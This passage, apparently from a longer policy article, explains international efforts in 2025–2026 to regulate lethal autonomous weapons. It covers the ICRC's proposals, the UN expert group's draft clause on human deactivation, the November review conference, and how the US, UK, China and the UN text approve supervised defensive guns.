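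Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the ICRC wants limits mainly because the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A supervisor who doesn't know what the weapon is about to attack has little to compare its behaviour with. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the ICRC contrasted these weapons with a bullet, whose path is distinct and predictable. The ICRC's 2019 paper on the technical side of human control also warned that supervisors may trust a machine too much, lose track of what it is doing or have too little time to take over. Patriot crews had the first two problems, and Phalanx crews have the third.

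The Phalanx would meet these limits fairly well. It shoots mainly at objects, at short range and usually over open sea, with a sailor at the panel. The ICRC has noted that armed forces already use most such weapons under similar restrictions. A Patriot battery under busy air routes would meet the limit on situations less easily.

One weakness of the proposal is that it is designed to protect civilians, while most of the people killed by mistake in the gun and Patriot accidents were military personnel on the weapon's own side. A warship far from any civilian could meet the limit on situations and still shoot down its own helicopter, whose crew would depend mainly on the supervision requirement for protection.

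In October 2023, the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general made similar requests to governments. They asked for limits on where, when and for how long autonomous weapons operate, and for effective human supervision and "timely" intervention and deactivation, according to TASS's *Главы ООН и МККК призвали начать переговоры по ограничению автономных систем оружия*. They wanted states to finish negotiating a binding treaty by 2026.

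### What the UN text requires

States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 a group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) worked on a shared draft. The 18 December 2025 version of the group's *Rolling text* would ban weapons that can't be used in line with the law of war, and any use whose effects commanders can't anticipate and limit as that law requires. It would not ban a weapon just because it lacks an off switch.

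Deactivation appears further down, among the measures that states "should" take to ensure human judgement and control. States should make sure that people can deactivate a weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that the weapon can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

The "and/or" means that a weapon can satisfy the clause even if nobody can stop it. Suppose a drone with no radio is set to search for army trucks and destroy itself after thirty minutes. If it attacks a bus in the fourth minute, nobody can intervene, but the timer still satisfies the clause. The draft doesn't define "timely" either, so even a state that chose the human option would have to decide for itself how many seconds that allows.

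Other measures in the same list could have prevented the attack. The draft says states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can carry out alone, and should keep it within a defined perimeter. These limits are close to the ICRC's, but the draft only recommends them. Under the draft, states should also reduce automation bias and give operators displays they can understand, which would help with errors that supervisors fail to notice.

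The draft recommends a legal check on any modification that significantly changes how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. This adds little for the United States, which already reviews such changes, but it would matter more in a country without such a process.

By the last week of negotiations, in September 2026, paragraph 36 of the text covered deactivation. In a statement to the meeting, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch listed "the ability to deactivate or neutralize" the weapon among the points to keep. It also asked that the word "human" apply to both "judgment" and "control". Negotiators later settled on "control and human judgment". According to a UN transcript, Greece said it preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the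 control.

The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September. The deactivation clause probably survived in some form, since it isn't among the cuts listed in Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). At the insistence of states including Russia and the United States, negotiators removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

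They also removed references to design and development, which could weaken any clause on stopping a weapon. A commander can choose a smaller search area on the day of an attack, but can't add a radio receiver or an abort function to a munition built without one. When armed forces buy a weapon, they specify how people will interact with it, according to a briefing by the Swedish research institute SIPRI, summarized by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026).

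The chair had already dropped a paragraph that, in the December draft, said states "shall refrain" from making, buying or transferring autonomous weapons that can't comply with the law of war. According to the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September, the chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria regretted that the paragraph had been dropped.

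### Whether a supervised gun counts

The report's description of a lethal autonomous weapon probably includes supervised guns. According to a UN transcript, the chair said for the record before the group adopted it that the description depends on what a system can do, and that the group had rejected wording based on a system's purpose or primary function. A Phalanx therefore fits the description, even though its purpose is defensive and a sailor is watching. The December draft allowed some types of system to be excluded later, and defensive guns would be an obvious candidate.

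The chair also clarified that a person chooses a group of targets when the people planning the attack identify a particular formation, but not when the weapon picks its own targets from within a class. This is very close to the American rule, and it leaves the same doubt about whether a formation still counts as the planners' choice after it has scattered.

States still disagree about when a person has to be in control. In 2025 the chair asked delegations whether people could exercise control indirectly, before the system selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Britain's policy allows such indirect control. Türkiye said in September 2026 that it did not read the text as requiring constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia agreed that human control is important but said each state should decide its form. One state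 could then count a working veto as human control, while another could count the decision to launch.

### The November conference

Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed that the convention's review conference in November 2026 start negotiations on binding rules. By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. But the convention works by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

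On 21 November the conference agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument. The experts will also recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC called this a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had called for negotiations in an October resolution in a UN General Assembly committee. The Assembly decides by vote, so supporters could start talks there without Russian or American consent. Any resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and several of the weapons' main makers might stay out.

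The United States opposes new rules, arguing that existing law already applies and that automated targeting can hit military targets more accurately, with less harm to civilians. Russia makes similar arguments. This may well be true of some weapons, but it is an argument against banning autonomy in general, not against requiring a state to show that a supervisor can stop a supervised weapon in time before fielding it. A treaty could require this without banning any weapons.

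### Who approves the gun

For a new gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles, with a sailor who can override it, the public rules give these answers:

| System | Who approves the gun | What the sailor's override changes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The service that wants it, through the ordinary buying process | The gun can skip senior review |
| United Kingdom | If it uses AI, officials at a level that depends on its risk | It may lower the assessed risk |
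| China | Not public | The gun counts as acceptable, if it also meets the other conditions |
| UN text | Each state decides | It is one recommended form of control |

Britain and the United States both review the legality of new weapons, and the UN draft recommends that every state do so. A lawyer conducting such a review might ask how fast the operator can react, but neither country's rules nor the UN draft sets a maximum reaction time.

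The American rule is the most detailed of the four and the only one that publicly links a lighter approval process to a person's ability to override the weapon, which makes its weak point easier to see. Outsiders cannot tell whether a Chinese gun gets a stricter review than an American one or hardly any review.
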